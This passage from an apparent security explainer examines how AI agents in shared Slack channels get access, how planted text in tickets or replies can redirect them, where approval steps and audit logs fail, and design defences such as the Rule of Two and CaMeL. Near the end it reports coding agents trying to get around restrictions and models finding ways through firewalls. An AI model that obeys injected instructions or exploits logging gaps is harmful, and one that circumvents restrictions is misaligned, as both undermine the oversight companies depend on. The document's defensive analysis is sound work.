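A channel gets all the bundles from these levels combined. According to Anthropic's documentation, if two bundles contain a key for the same system, Claude uses the one attached at the narrowest level and doesn't try the other if the system rejects that key. An administrator can therefore give the whole workspace a read-only key to the warehouse and give the data team's private channel one that can also write to it. A channel gets the repositories from every level, so if an administrator attaches the payment repository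 to the whole workspace, removing it from one channel's bundle won't keep it out of that channel.

Each private channel has a separate identity, while the public channels in a workspace share one. The agent in the legal team's private channel can't read code unless an administrator has granted that channel access, and the agent in the engineering channel can't read legal documents.

Anthropic says that a member who can't read a repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow it. It calls this unusual but "a necessary step" towards agents that work on their own and with several people at once. In the example, all 40 members could use the agent to read the payment code, while GitHub's access list would still show 12 people and one app.

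This option solves both problems that arise when the agent acts as the user. The agent's access stays the same when a second person joins the thread, and a scheduled task keeps working after its creator leaves. An administrator can also end the agent's access more easily, by revoking one identity instead of checking dozens of personal accounts.

Anthropic also suggests avoiding the confused deputy problem by limiting each channel's access to what its least-privileged member may see. This would work, but in the example the agent couldn't read the repository, because 28 members can't, and the 12 who work on the code would have to use the agent somewhere else.

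The same post says the teams that get the most out of Claude "grant it generous access from the start", but its closing advice is more cautious and recommends starting with a few channels and making "one deliberate grant at a time". An administrator who followed the first piece of advice could easily make the payment repository available in the 40-person channel.

### Whose account is behind the agent?

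Agent identity keeps personal access out of the channel only if the agent uses its own account. Tenable found that for some services, such as Google Drive, a bundle uses the credential of the administrator who connected it. If an administrator signs in with their own account, everyone in the channel can use Claude to read whatever that account can open. Anthropic's setup guide warns against this and tells administrators to create a dedicated account.

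OpenAI leaves more of this choice to the people who build its workspace agents, which are shared agents that staff create in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two authentication modes, and the builder picks one for each connected app:

- **End-user account.** Each person who runs the agent signs in with their own account, so the agent acts as the user.
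- **Agent-owned account.** The agent uses one shared connection for everyone, and nobody has to sign in during the run.

In Slack, every app has to use a shared connection. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (29 April 2026) explains that Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in. An agent may therefore act as the user in ChatGPT but not in Slack. If a builder switches the agent to shared connections to add it to a channel, people there may reach data they couldn't reach through the same agent in ChatGPT.

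OpenAI recommends a service account for the shared connection but also lets builders use their own accounts. If a builder does this, colleagues can read data and take actions as the builder through the agent. OpenAI warns about this risk and suggests limiting such an agent to a trusted channel of company employees. Administrators can decide which roles may publish agents with these connections.

Using a builder's account combines the weaknesses of the other arrangements, because the agent has one person's broad access and takes requests from everyone else. If one of the 12 built the agent with their own GitHub account, all 40 members could use it to read the payment code. They might also read other private repositories the builder can open, unless the builder had limited the agent's access.

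### Channel membership as access control

Tenable, a security company, sent Anthropic its observations on this model a week after Claude Tag's launch and published its analysis on 15 July 2026. It found that Claude Tag doesn't link the Slack user who makes a request to that person's permissions in GitHub or any other connected service. Tenable concluded that "Slack channel configuration is now part of your access-control surface".

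Before the agent arrived, an employee who wanted to read the payment code had to ask the repository's owner. Now anyone invited to the channel can read it through the agent without approval from anyone responsible for the repository. The colleague who invites a 41st person may not know which bundle is attached to the channel.

People can also keep access they should have lost. If one of the 12 moves to another team and the repository's owner removes them from GitHub, they can still read the code through the agent until somebody also removes them from the Slack channel. The Cloud Security Alliance says companies rarely map who can use each channel's agent, so access spreads as channel membership changes. It doesn't give figures for how often this happens, but the gap follows from managing GitHub access and Slack channel membership separately.

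A channel's name can also affect access, because administrators can attach a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern, such as "inc-" for incident channels. Anthropic warns that anyone who can rename a channel can move it into or out of such a pattern. Adding "inc-" to the start of a channel's name can therefore give the people in it access to a company's incident tools.

A bundle attached to the whole workspace is even less restricted. According to Anthropic, a group direct message that includes Claude gets the workspace's bundles, because administrators can't attach a bundle to an individual group conversation. For a limited time, an employee without a Claude account can also message Claude privately and use the same bundles that a channel they could create would get. An administrator should assume that any employee who may use Claude can reach whatever is in a workspace bundle.

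The agent's access can extend to people at other companies. Claude doesn't answer in Slack Connect channels by default, but an administrator can allow it. Claude doesn't inherit the workspace's bundles there, but it keeps any attached directly to the channel, including those attached before the channel was shared. Anthropic says the partner company's staff can use these bundles. A team therefore has to check the agent's access, as well as the old messages, before it opens a channel to a supplier.

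Anthropic's reply is public only through Tenable's account. Tenable submitted its report on 30 June through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Anthropic replied the same day and explained the access model in detail. After Tenable followed up, Anthropic said on 2 July that it had passed the feedback on administrators' experience to its product team, which would consider it for the setup process and documentation. Tenable presents the access model as a design that companies need to configure carefully, and doesn't call it a vulnerability.

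Tenable's article mentions an ongoing partnership with Anthropic, and its wording is mild in places. For example, it says that channel invitations "do not confer new permissions on the invitee". The new member's GitHub permissions do stay the same, and the agent gains no new abilities, but the new member can now read the payment code, which is what the repository's owner will care about.

Anthropic and Tenable both treat channel membership as a form of access control. Anthropic's documentation says that when a bundle is attached to a public channel, the rule for joining that channel "becomes the effective access control". Tenable advises companies to review bundles and channel members together, and to let only named administrators add people to channels with sensitive access. Tenable also recommends that the agent act as the user where the job allows it. A company can restrict who may address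 the agent, but everyone allowed to do so gets the same access in the channel.

### Requiring both permissions

In its June post, Anthropic announced plans for an "identity-aware overlay" that would let Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the requesting user's permissions allow it. Anthropic also plans just-in-time grants, which would let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access.

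In the example, the combined check would let 12 people use the agent to read the repository, the same number as if the agent acted as the user. But the combined check would limit the agent to systems an administrator had approved for the channel, whereas an agent acting as the user might have access to every system that person can open. If one of the 12 asked the agent to read a ticket with a planted instruction, the instruction couldn't make the agent use that person's email unless the channel's settings also allowed email.

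The overlay does not appear to have shipped. The Cloud Security Alliance describes it as "announced but not yet shipped" and advises companies to set up access as if it didn't exist. Anthropic's current documentation doesn't mention the overlay and still says that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked".

However, Anthropic now lets members use their personal connectors (the tools they have linked to their own Claude accounts) in channels. Tenable wrote in July that people using Claude in a channel couldn't bring their own privileges with them, but that is no longer true.

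In Anthropic's example, someone in a channel asks Claude to find a free half hour in their calendar. Claude asks them, in a prompt only they can see, whether it may use their connectors. If they allow it with review, Claude reads the calendar through their account, shows them the result, and posts it once they approve. When a colleague makes the same request, Claude can use only the colleague's own calendar. Scheduled work never uses personal connectors.

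Personal connectors are useful, but they let Claude reach anything that either the channel or the asker can access, whereas the combined check would require both to have access. Anthropic confirms that Claude can still use the channel's connectors to summarise a document that the asker's own account can't open. All 40 people in the example would therefore keep their access to the payment code through the channel's bundle.

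Personal connectors can also bring in data that an administrator has kept out of the channel. If the bundle didn't include the payment repository, one of the 12 could still use their own GitHub connection and post the answer where the other 28 can see it. Anthropic offers no organisation-wide setting to turn off personal connectors in channels, so a company that wants to keep a service out of channels has to restrict the connector itself.

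Even so, leaving the repository out of the bundle and letting the 12 use their own connections would be safer than giving all 40 access. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require people to review every result from a personal connector before Claude posts it. Without that setting, members can choose to have Claude hold back only the results that look sensitive. Anthropic calls this check "a screen, not a guarantee" and says it doesn't consider whether other people in the channel have the same access. Anthropic's listed examples of sensitive content include keys and unannounced plans, but not ordinary source code.

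OpenAI has taken a similar approach with @ChatGPT, a separate assistant that became available in Slack and Microsoft Teams on 29 September, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Enterprise Admin Checklist* (2026). OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* explains that the assistant runs on a service account and uses connections set up by the company using it. It doesn't inherit the asker's access, but it can ask to use that person's apps for some requests. When several people take part, it may also ask someone to confirm that a task is for them, which partly addresses the problem of people steering each other's work.

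@ChatGPT can ask for a user's permission in the middle of a Slack conversation, despite the limit OpenAI described for workspace agents in April. If the request expires, the user can retry by mentioning @ChatGPT again. @ChatGPT still doesn't require the user to have access to whatever the company's own connections can open.

Unlike Claude Tag, @ChatGPT doesn't switch to the sender's linked account just because the request comes in a direct message, according to OpenAI. An employee who uses both can't assume that a private request is limited to their own permissions.

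A true combined check would be harder to build than either of these features. It would have to match each Slack user to their account in every connected system, and Tenable found no such matching in Claude Tag. Scheduled work would need a separate rule, because there is no user present whose permissions could be checked. The company would also have to decide whether the check applied to everyone who gave the agent instructions in a thread or only to the person who started it.

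It wouldn't control who reads the answer either. If one of the 12 asked about the payment code, both permissions would be in place, so all 40 members could read the answer unless the agent replied privately.

### If the channel is public

Now suppose the same channel is public, and any of the workspace's 5,000 employees can join and ask the agent a question. The table shows how many of them could use the agent to read the payment repository, assuming nobody uses another person's access by steering that person's thread.

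| Whose permissions count | Private channel | Public channel |
|---|---|---|
| The asker's | 12 | 12 |
| The agent's, with the repository in the channel's bundle | 40 | 5,000 |
| Both, with the repository in the channel's bundle | 12 | 12 |
| The agent's, limited to what every possible member may see | 0 | 0 |

The change affects the agent identity option most. Another 4,960 people can now use the agent to read the code, although nobody has changed a setting in GitHub. This is why Anthropic tells administrators to keep more powerful credentials in private channels.

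Whether the agent acts as the user or applies the combined check, only 12 people can ask it for the code, but all 5,000 can read its reply. The 12 therefore have to treat every question about the repository as a decision to publish the answer to the whole company.

The agent in the public channel should have access only to what all 5,000 employees may see. For the payment code, the company could open a private channel with only the 12 people who can already read the repository. All 12 could then use the agent under any of the three options, and nobody else would see its answers. Somebody would still have to keep the channel's membership matched to the repository's access list, because under agent identity a 13th member could ask about the code as soon as they joined.

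## Which limits on an agent are enforced, and which only guide it?

A company that doesn't want its agent to post customers' details can instruct it not to, or it can remove the agent's access to the payment log. The instruction is added to the agent's context, and the model will usually follow it. Removing access works even if the model ignores its instructions, because the agent can't read the log.

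Vendors acknowledge that written instructions are weaker than enforced limits. Anthropic calls Claude Tag's custom instructions, which Claude reads in every session, "guidance, not an enforced guardrail", and tells administrators to block actions with access controls instead. Anthropic also treats Claude Code's instruction files as guidance. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, a developer has to use a hook, which is code that runs before a tool call and can refuse it. OpenAI advises companies that their controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". Instructions can't meet that standard, because they work only if the model interprets them correctly and follows them.

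Instructions are also easy to change. By default, anyone in a channel who belongs to the company's Claude organisation can edit that channel's instructions through a link under Claude's replies, although an administrator can block this. Edits apply only to new threads, so if a team adds a rule at noon against posting customer details, threads started that morning still use the old instructions.

Some limits can be either enforced or written as guidance. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* told members that if they wanted Claude to speak only when mentioned, they should save that instruction in the channel's memory. This depended on Claude reading and obeying the instruction, and anyone in the channel could have asked Claude to forget it. By August, any member could turn off a "Respond automatically" switch instead.

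### Who may address the agent, and where

By default, anyone in a connected Slack workspace can use Claude Tag, even without a Claude account, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*. An Owner can limit access to people with an account in the company's Claude organisation or, on the Enterprise plan, to people whose role includes permission to use it.

If an administrator turns on the Enterprise restriction without creating custom roles, it blocks people who have no account but none of the organisation's ordinary members. This is because every built-in role includes the permission, and a person with several roles keeps access if any one of them grants it.

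The restriction also applies everywhere, and Anthropic offers no way to list who may use Claude in a single channel. In the private channel with 40 members, an administrator couldn't limit use of the agent to the 12 people with access to the payment code while letting the other 28 use it elsewhere.

Administrators have finer control over where Claude works. They can switch it off in every channel and then turn it on in a few, for example during a pilot. If someone invites it into another channel, it won't answer. Administrators can also block channels by name in advance, such as any channel with "-confidential-" in its name. Direct messages need separate settings, and Anthropic warns that name blocks don't always work in large installations that link several workspaces.

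By default, the agent can search every public channel in the workspace, including channels it hasn't been added to. An Owner can limit the search to channels the agent is in, but Anthropic says most organisations can leave the wider setting on because a narrower search may miss useful context. In the failing-test example, the wider search might find last night's message about the payment setting. It could also find a message in a channel that only the message's author has joined, which is how PromptArmor's planted instruction reached Slack AI in 2024.

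A channel's setting overrides the workspace's, even when the channel's is looser, so an Owner who narrows search for the whole workspace should also check for channels where someone has already chosen the wider option. No setting turns workspace search off entirely, and none turns off web search in channels.

### When outsiders join

Claude Tag has three settings for channels that include guests. "Restrict", the default, keeps Claude from answering. "Full access" lets Claude keep most of its normal access. "Channel only" lets Claude answer but removes every connection, repository and instruction it would inherit from the workspace, leaving only those attached to the channel. Guests can then ask Claude to do work using the channel's own connectors. They can't approve a permission request, and nothing happens if they click the button.

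Access normally depends on who is present when a conversation starts. If a guest joins partway through, then under Anthropic's "Channel only" rule, the next message from a workspace member restarts the conversation with reduced access.

Removing inherited instructions can remove a safeguard just as an outsider arrives. Suppose the security team has written a workspace instruction telling Claude never to name customers. Under "Channel only", that instruction stops applying when a contractor joins, unless someone has repeated it in the channel's own instructions. Anthropic has a reason to withhold workspace instructions, since it tells administrators to assume that guests can see any instructions Claude follows in front of them. Access controls don't have this problem here, because the guest setting removes access instead of adding it.

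In Slack Connect channels, which include another company, "Full access" gives Claude no more access than "Channel only". In these channels, Claude also can't search the workspace, read other channels or set up scheduled work.

### What changed between July and December 2026

Anthropic has changed several of these limits since Pluto Security tested Claude Tag in July.

| Limit | July 2026 | December 2026 |
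|---|---|---|
| Thread replies from a member who may not use Claude | Claude saw that a message had arrived, but not its text | Claude reads the text, marked as coming from someone who can't use it |
| Posts by bots that mention Claude | Ignored in Pluto Security's tests | Can get a reply, except in Slack Connect channels |
| Slack Connect channels | Always off | Off by default, but an administrator can allow limited access |
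| Blocking a channel before anyone invites Claude | Not available | Available, by name pattern |
| Workspace search | All public channels | All public channels, or only those Claude is in |

The last two changes gave administrators more control, but the change to thread replies replaced an enforced limit with guidance. In July, an excluded member couldn't influence the model through a colleague's thread because the software withheld the text. Claude probably understands conversations better now that it can read these replies, but an instruction planted in one of them might work.

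The change for bots affects companies whose integrations copy outside text into Slack. In July, a relayed support ticket couldn't start a session by itself. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a post from an app, bot or workflow can get a reply if it mentions Claude, and the restriction on who may use Claude covers only messages people send themselves. This is useful for teams that want a monitoring alert to call the agent. Companies should check which integrations can mention Claude and whether their posts include text written by customers.

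### Human approval

Many products also ask a person to approve an agent's actions. OpenAI's workspace agents ask for approval before write actions by default, though the person who builds an agent can change this. Administrators can also turn off an action for everyone or restrict the values it accepts. For example, they could let agents create tickets in only one project, and that restriction would hold even if a hurried employee approved a ticket for another project.

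Slack has been more cautious with its own assistant, Slackbot. It launched Slackbot's connections to outside tools with read-only access and says tools that write or delete will require the user to confirm each action.

An approval step is an enforced limit only if ordinary software requires it. In its injection tests, Pluto Security found that Claude would not follow planted instructions to post, write to a repository or set up scheduled work unless the person who had made the request explicitly confirmed the action. But Claude chose to ask for confirmation, and Pluto Security warns companies not to treat such choices as a control they own.

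At Meta, an approval request would have shown the engineer that the agent was about to post its answer on the forum, and the engineer could easily have refused if they wanted it kept private. Noticing that the advice was wrong would have taken much more work. People reviewing approval requests are therefore more likely to catch a wrong destination than a wrong answer.

People often approve actions that are plainly dangerous. Simon Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, quotes an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid developers using Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode, in which software rather than the user decides whether an action may proceed, would have blocked 89% of those actions.

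Anthropic published the experiment to support making auto mode the default, and developers in a paid study may take less care than they would with their employer's systems. Even so, 13.6% is low enough to rule out frequent approval requests as a main defence. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous actions. Auto mode replaces a tired person's judgment with an automated check, so it reduces the risk without making a harmful action impossible.

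Approval probably works best when requests are rare and the person can see what matters at a glance, such as which channel a message will go to or how large a refund is. A request to run a long command meets neither condition if the agent runs dozens of them in a session.

### Jobs that outlive the request

A standing job, called a routine in Claude Tag, is work that an agent repeats without a new request. Anthropic's *Set up routines* gives examples such as summarizing open threads every weekday morning, watching several channels for a topic, and giving updates on a pull request until it merges. Each routine uses the channel's connections.

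In July, Pluto Security asked Claude in one plain sentence to post a daily status note. Claude created the scheduled job without asking anyone to confirm it. Any channel member could have created it the same way, and any other member could have edited or stopped it.

Anthropic points out that a routine can't reach anything the channel can't. That limits what one run can do, but the routine's permission lasts much longer than a single request's. An engineer who asks about today's failing test will probably read the answer. If the same engineer schedules a check for six every morning, the agent will read new tickets and logs, including any text strangers added overnight, and after a few weeks perhaps nobody will look at the results.

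In July, routines kept running after their creators left the organisation and stopped only if someone removed those people from the channel. Pluto Security recommends making this removal a standard step when an employee leaves. Removing Claude from a channel does not permanently remove its routines, which stay on record and come back if someone adds Claude again.

Some standing work doesn't run on a schedule. In one of Anthropic's recipes, a member tells Claude to check every request it is tagged on in a channel for duplicates and pass it to the right person. Claude saves this instruction in the channel's memory, so an administrator who reviews only the scheduled jobs would miss it.

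In July, Claude Tag had no setting that required approval for new routines. Pluto Security advised restricting who can use Claude, since anyone who can address it can also give it permanent work. Claude Code has a separate feature, also called routines, and Anthropic says those run without approval prompts.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Individual settings don't show an administrator whether a combination of them is dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simple test. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three of these capabilities:

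- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text an attacker might have written
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

A single connector can give an agent untrusted input, private data and a way to leak that data. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues filed by strangers, read private repositories and create pull requests that exposed their contents.

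Willison advises removing one of the three instead of trying to filter out attacks. Security companies say their products catch 95% of prompt injections, but he replies that 95% is a failing grade in web security because an attacker will look for the remaining 5%.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for agent developers. "Until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally (quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, for instance by approving its actions (Blockchain.News, *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*).

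Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes "changing state", which means altering something, such as deleting a file or paying a refund, even if no data leaves. The wrong refund that Zhang and colleagues tested involves no data theft, so the Rule of Two covers it but the trifecta doesn't.

Neither rule is meant to prevent ordinary mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted text but can see private systems and post to a forum complies with Meta's rule, because it has only two of the properties the rule restricts. It could still publish bad advice without approval, as Meta's own agent did less than five months after the rule came out.

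### Applying the Rule of Two to a channel agent

The agent investigating the failing checkout test has all three properties. It reads support tickets written by shoppers, can query the payment log, and can post in the channel and open pull requests. The table shows what it would have to give up to comply without supervision.

| Property removed | What the agent can still do | What the team loses |
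|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Query internal systems, change code and post answers | Help with tickets, outside documentation and any log that quotes a visitor |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Read the ticket, reproduce the fault with invented customers and propose a fix | The payment log and, on a strict reading, the company's private code |
| Changing state and communicating externally | Read the ticket and the log, and show its findings to the engineer | Pull requests, new tickets, channel posts and scheduled reports |

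Removing untrustworthy inputs is the hardest of these for a debugging agent. The payment log may contain names and messages that shoppers typed, and removing them would take away some of the evidence the agent needs. A company could give the agent a filtered log containing only fields that outsiders can't fill with free text, such as times and error codes, but it would have to build the filter.

Stripe's devboxes come closest to removing private data, because they can't reach real user data. Minions still work on Stripe's private code, though, so the design limits what an attacker could steal but doesn't meet the strictest version of the rule.

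An agent that can't change anything or communicate externally can only do research. The engineer reads its findings privately, decides what the channel should see and writes the fix. This keeps the ticket and the log but gives up most of what people want from an agent in a shared channel.

The company could instead keep all three properties and require approval for the two steps that matter, posting the answer and opening the pull request. The whole task would then need only two approvals, and engineers already review pull requests. But the agent would have to wait for a person, so it couldn't finish a scheduled check at six in the morning.

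The rule applies to each session, so the work could be split, with one session reading the ticket and another querying the log. The split helps only if what passes between the sessions is too narrow to carry an instruction, such as an order number in a fixed format. If the first session passes on a free-text summary, an instruction planted in the ticket could survive in it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

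*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that builds this kind of division into the agent itself. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A reading model extracts information from tickets, emails and web pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against the company's policies before making it.

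In the checkout example, the engineer asks the agent to find out what went wrong with the order in a ticket. The planning model writes a program that fetches the ticket, has the reading model pick out the order number, looks up that order in the log and sends the result to the engineer. A sentence planted in the ticket can't add a step that emails the log to a stranger, because the planning model finished the program before anything read the ticket. If the planted text changes the order number, the agent may look up the wrong order, but a policy can still stop it from showing the log to anyone without access to it.

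CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated tasks with its security guarantees in place, a fairly small drop from the 84% completed by an undefended agent. The drop could be larger for a coding agent. CaMeL works best when the steps are clear from the request, but debugging is hard to plan in advance because each step depends on the previous result. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. The design doesn't protect against false statements in a ticket that lead the agent to a wrong answer without changing its steps.

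Willison called CaMeL "a promising new direction" in April 2025, but he notes that such designs are for developers and don't help people who combine tools in an agent somebody else built. A company that buys an agent for Slack is mostly in that position. It can choose the agent's connections and settings but can't change how the vendor's software separates the plan from the data.

### Do these limits make agents less useful?

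Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people don't yet appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. The checkout example supports this, since in every row of the table the team loses something it wanted. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, says that requiring approval instead of removing a capability shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". The experiment with dangerous commands supports that claim, at least when approval requests are frequent.

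Willison replies that the three capabilities aren't equally valuable. He thinks the outbound route is by far the easiest to restrict without making an agent much less useful, and he welcomed Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI made available in June 2026. The mode limits ChatGPT's network requests with fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. Planted text can still reach ChatGPT and make an answer wrong, but it has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode "is not meant for everyone" because it removes some functionality.

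This reply is weaker for an agent in a shared channel, because posting is most of its job and a post can itself disclose data. Restricting the outbound route there means keeping outsiders out of the channel and turning off link previews, as well as blocking the sandbox's requests. An internal team can do all of that and still get its answers in the thread. If the channel is shared with a supplier, outsiders are already in it, so it is probably better to remove the agent's access to private data.

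Companies can also divide an agent's capabilities among several channels. Pluto Security suggests separate channels for work that only reads and summarises and for work that changes things, so that a busy discussion channel doesn't also hold credentials with write access. The company keeps every capability, but tasks that need all of them together become less convenient. People will be tempted to copy text from one channel to the other by hand, which would bring untrusted text into the channel that can make changes.

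Anthropic argues that better defences could make such limits unnecessary. It hired the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios on coding agents, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against its three Claude 5 models in auto mode. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, wrote that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Zero successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, but even if all the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% per attempt. Repeating the same scenarios also provides less evidence than testing new ones, and the tests covered Claude Code, not an agent in a Slack channel. Willison said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package when a project's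 instructions presented it as a normal step. He was also struck by how well the leading models find ways through firewalls when they think an instruction comes from a credible source, which made him want to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

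## What can an organisation see of what its agents did?

When an agent posts something it shouldn't have, or someone suspects that planted text redirected it, the company needs to find out what the agent did and who asked for it. Anthropic tells Claude Tag administrators that "there is no per-action log of every task and who asked", so they have to reconstruct what happened from several records.

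### What each record shows

| Record | What it can answer | What it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slack thread | Who asked, who joined in and what the agent told them | What the agent read or did without mentioning it |
| Session transcript | What text the agent read and which tools it used | Why the model chose a particular step |
| Network export | Which outside hosts the agent tried to reach, and in whose thread | Whether the agent made other requests |
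| Connected service's own log | What the agent did in that service | Which person asked for it |

The thread is the easiest record to read and to change, since people can edit or delete their messages. The transcript, which Anthropic stores separately, is harder to tamper with. According to Anthropic, deleting a Slack message doesn't remove it from a transcript that already includes it, so if an attacker plants an instruction and later deletes it, the transcript should still contain the words the agent read.

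A company on the Enterprise plan can open a session from its thread, and can also list all its sessions and download their transcripts through the Compliance API, an interface for audit and security software. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that the transcripts include the prompts, Claude's responses, and the tool calls with their results, but not images or the model's thinking.

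By default, the API also cuts each tool input and each piece of text in a tool result to 10,000 bytes, or a few pages. If the agent read a long payment log, the customer's details might be in the missing part. A reviewer who knows to request more can get up to about a megabyte of each piece.

A connected service's own log is usually the best evidence of what changed, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's records. The log shows which service account made the change, and Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Tag* recommends giving that account an obvious name, such as "claude-tag-github". If several channels share the account, its name won't show which channel the request came from.

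### Who caused this pull request?

Suppose a pull request in the checkout repository changes a payment setting, and a reviewer wants to know who asked for it. GitHub lists the Claude GitHub App as the author. The pull request links to the Slack thread it came from, so the reviewer opens the thread.

The pull request came from the thread about the failing checkout test. The engineer started the session, but the colleague's reply about the payment setting probably led to the pull request. A log with a single "requested by" field would have shown only the engineer.

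The transcript can show who sent each message, and the API's list of sessions can show who started the session, though Anthropic says either field can be blank. The transcript also shows what Claude read just before it edited the setting. If that was a customer's support ticket rather than the colleague's message, the reviewer should check the ticket for a planted instruction. Without the model's thinking, the order of events suggests why Claude made the edit but doesn't prove it.

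Searching the transcripts by employee can mislead an investigator. The API's user filter matches the session's owner, and when someone starts a session by tagging Claude in a channel, the owner is the agent. A search for the engineer would therefore miss this session, and the investigator might conclude that the engineer had never used Claude there. Anthropic's documentation mentions the exclusion, but it would be easy to overlook. It is safer to list every session in the period and then check who started each one.

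The trail can also lead to a thread in a private channel. A reviewer who isn't a member of the channel can't read the thread, so they need a member's help or access to the transcripts.

If a routine produced the pull request, the thread may not contain a recent request. Anthropic says the details of each routine on its Activity page show who created it. Pluto Security wrote in July that the page showed a routine's schedule and prompt but not its creator, although Anthropic's documentation from that month said the name was there. Even if the page names the creator, that person may not be responsible for the instruction that ran, because other channel members can edit a routine.

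When Claude uses a member's personal connector, the service records the action under that member's name. Someone who saw only the service's log could think the member had done it themselves.

### What the network export leaves out

The network export is a file listing the requests Claude made through Agent Proxy in a given hour. In July, the testers for Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* had Claude create a GitHub issue, but they found no trace of it in the exports for that hour or the hours around it.

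Anthropic's documentation page *Review what Claude Tag has done* said the export did not include Git traffic or calls to MCP tools. An administrator who relied on the export would therefore have missed the agent pushing code and filing issues, which are among the most consequential things a coding agent does.

Another tester, derivai, counted 420 entries in the export, from 24 sessions over three hours, and described them in *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, a newsletter article published soon after the launch. Each entry identified the Slack user, channel and thread, which would be very useful after an incident. None recorded an explicit decision to allow a request. derivai's explanation is that traffic to approved hosts bypassed the proxy and so was not logged. If so, the export recorded failed requests better than successful ones, which matter more to someone investigating a leak.

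Anthropic now warns more broadly that the export is "best effort" and that Claude may have made a request even if the export has no entry for it. The export can help confirm that an agent contacted a host, but administrators should also check the connected service's log and, on the Enterprise plan, the transcript.

### What Anthropic has added since July

Anthropic's July documentation listed four places to look for Claude Tag's activity. The main addition since then is access to transcripts through the Compliance API. Transcripts should fill much of the gap that Pluto Security found, because they include tool calls such as the one that created the GitHub issue. Companies on the cheaper Team plan don't get this access, so they have to open sessions one at a time from their threads.

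In August, Anthropic extended its Compliance API to Claude Code and to Cowork, its agent for general office work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says companies can retrieve prompts, responses and tool activity together. But when an agent runs on an engineer's laptop, Anthropic captures only what reaches its servers. The transcript can show that Claude asked to run a script and what the script returned, but not everything the script did on the laptop. The API still doesn't cover Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud.

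According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, the log of administrative and other activity can go back as far as six years, but recording begins only when a company first enables the Compliance API. A company therefore has to enable it before an incident, because it can't recover earlier entries.

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list further controls for Enterprise customers, announced on 5 November. One of these, inference hooks, can block data before it reaches Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* reports that every prompt and tool response goes to the customer's own security server, which allows or denies it. In the checkout example, the server could reject a log entry containing a customer's card number. The company could also keep its own record of what passed through, independent of Anthropic's storage.

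### What Slack and OpenAI say they log

Slack says every action by its own AI features creates an audit entry with the acting user, the action and the relevant context. This trail is simpler than Claude Tag's because Slackbot calls outside tools as the user who made the request, so both Slack and the connected tool can record that person.

Slack also logs other vendors' AI tools when they use MCP to read Slack data or act in Slack. Its logs can cover only what happens in or through Slack, although it presents itself as a "governance layer" for a company's AI tools. If another vendor's agent reads a Slack message and then changes a file on GitHub over its own connection, the company needs GitHub's log to see the change.

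OpenAI's April 2026 security overview lists more logged events for its workspace agents: the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, requests to connected apps, changes to schedules, and every time an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory. Enterprise customers can also retrieve a trace of every run and a history of every change to an agent's configuration. The history would help a company find out whether a builder had switched off an approval step before an incident.

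This sounds closer to the per-action log that Claude Tag lacks. But OpenAI's agents use shared connections in Slack, and the overview doesn't specify whether the log of a Slack run includes the name of the person who requested it.

OpenAI exports its logs in files that nobody can alter, and says 99% of events appear within 30 minutes. That is fast enough for an investigation, but often too slow to stop an agent from posting a secret.

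Slack and OpenAI wrote their own lists, while outsiders tested Claude Tag's export, which is partly why it looks worse. Before relying on any agent's records, a company would do well to run the same test, by having the agent take a harmless action and then looking for it in the log.

### Too many sessions to read

A complete record doesn't help if nobody reads it. River's 59,918 sessions in 30 days come to about 2,000 a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, Shopify would need about 31 people reading transcripts full time. A session with 50 tool calls would probably take longer than five minutes to read.

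OpenAI uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents' sessions. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the model reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules, and assigns each suspicious case a severity. People then review those cases.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as sustained scheming. The most common concern was agents trying to get around restrictions to finish a task.

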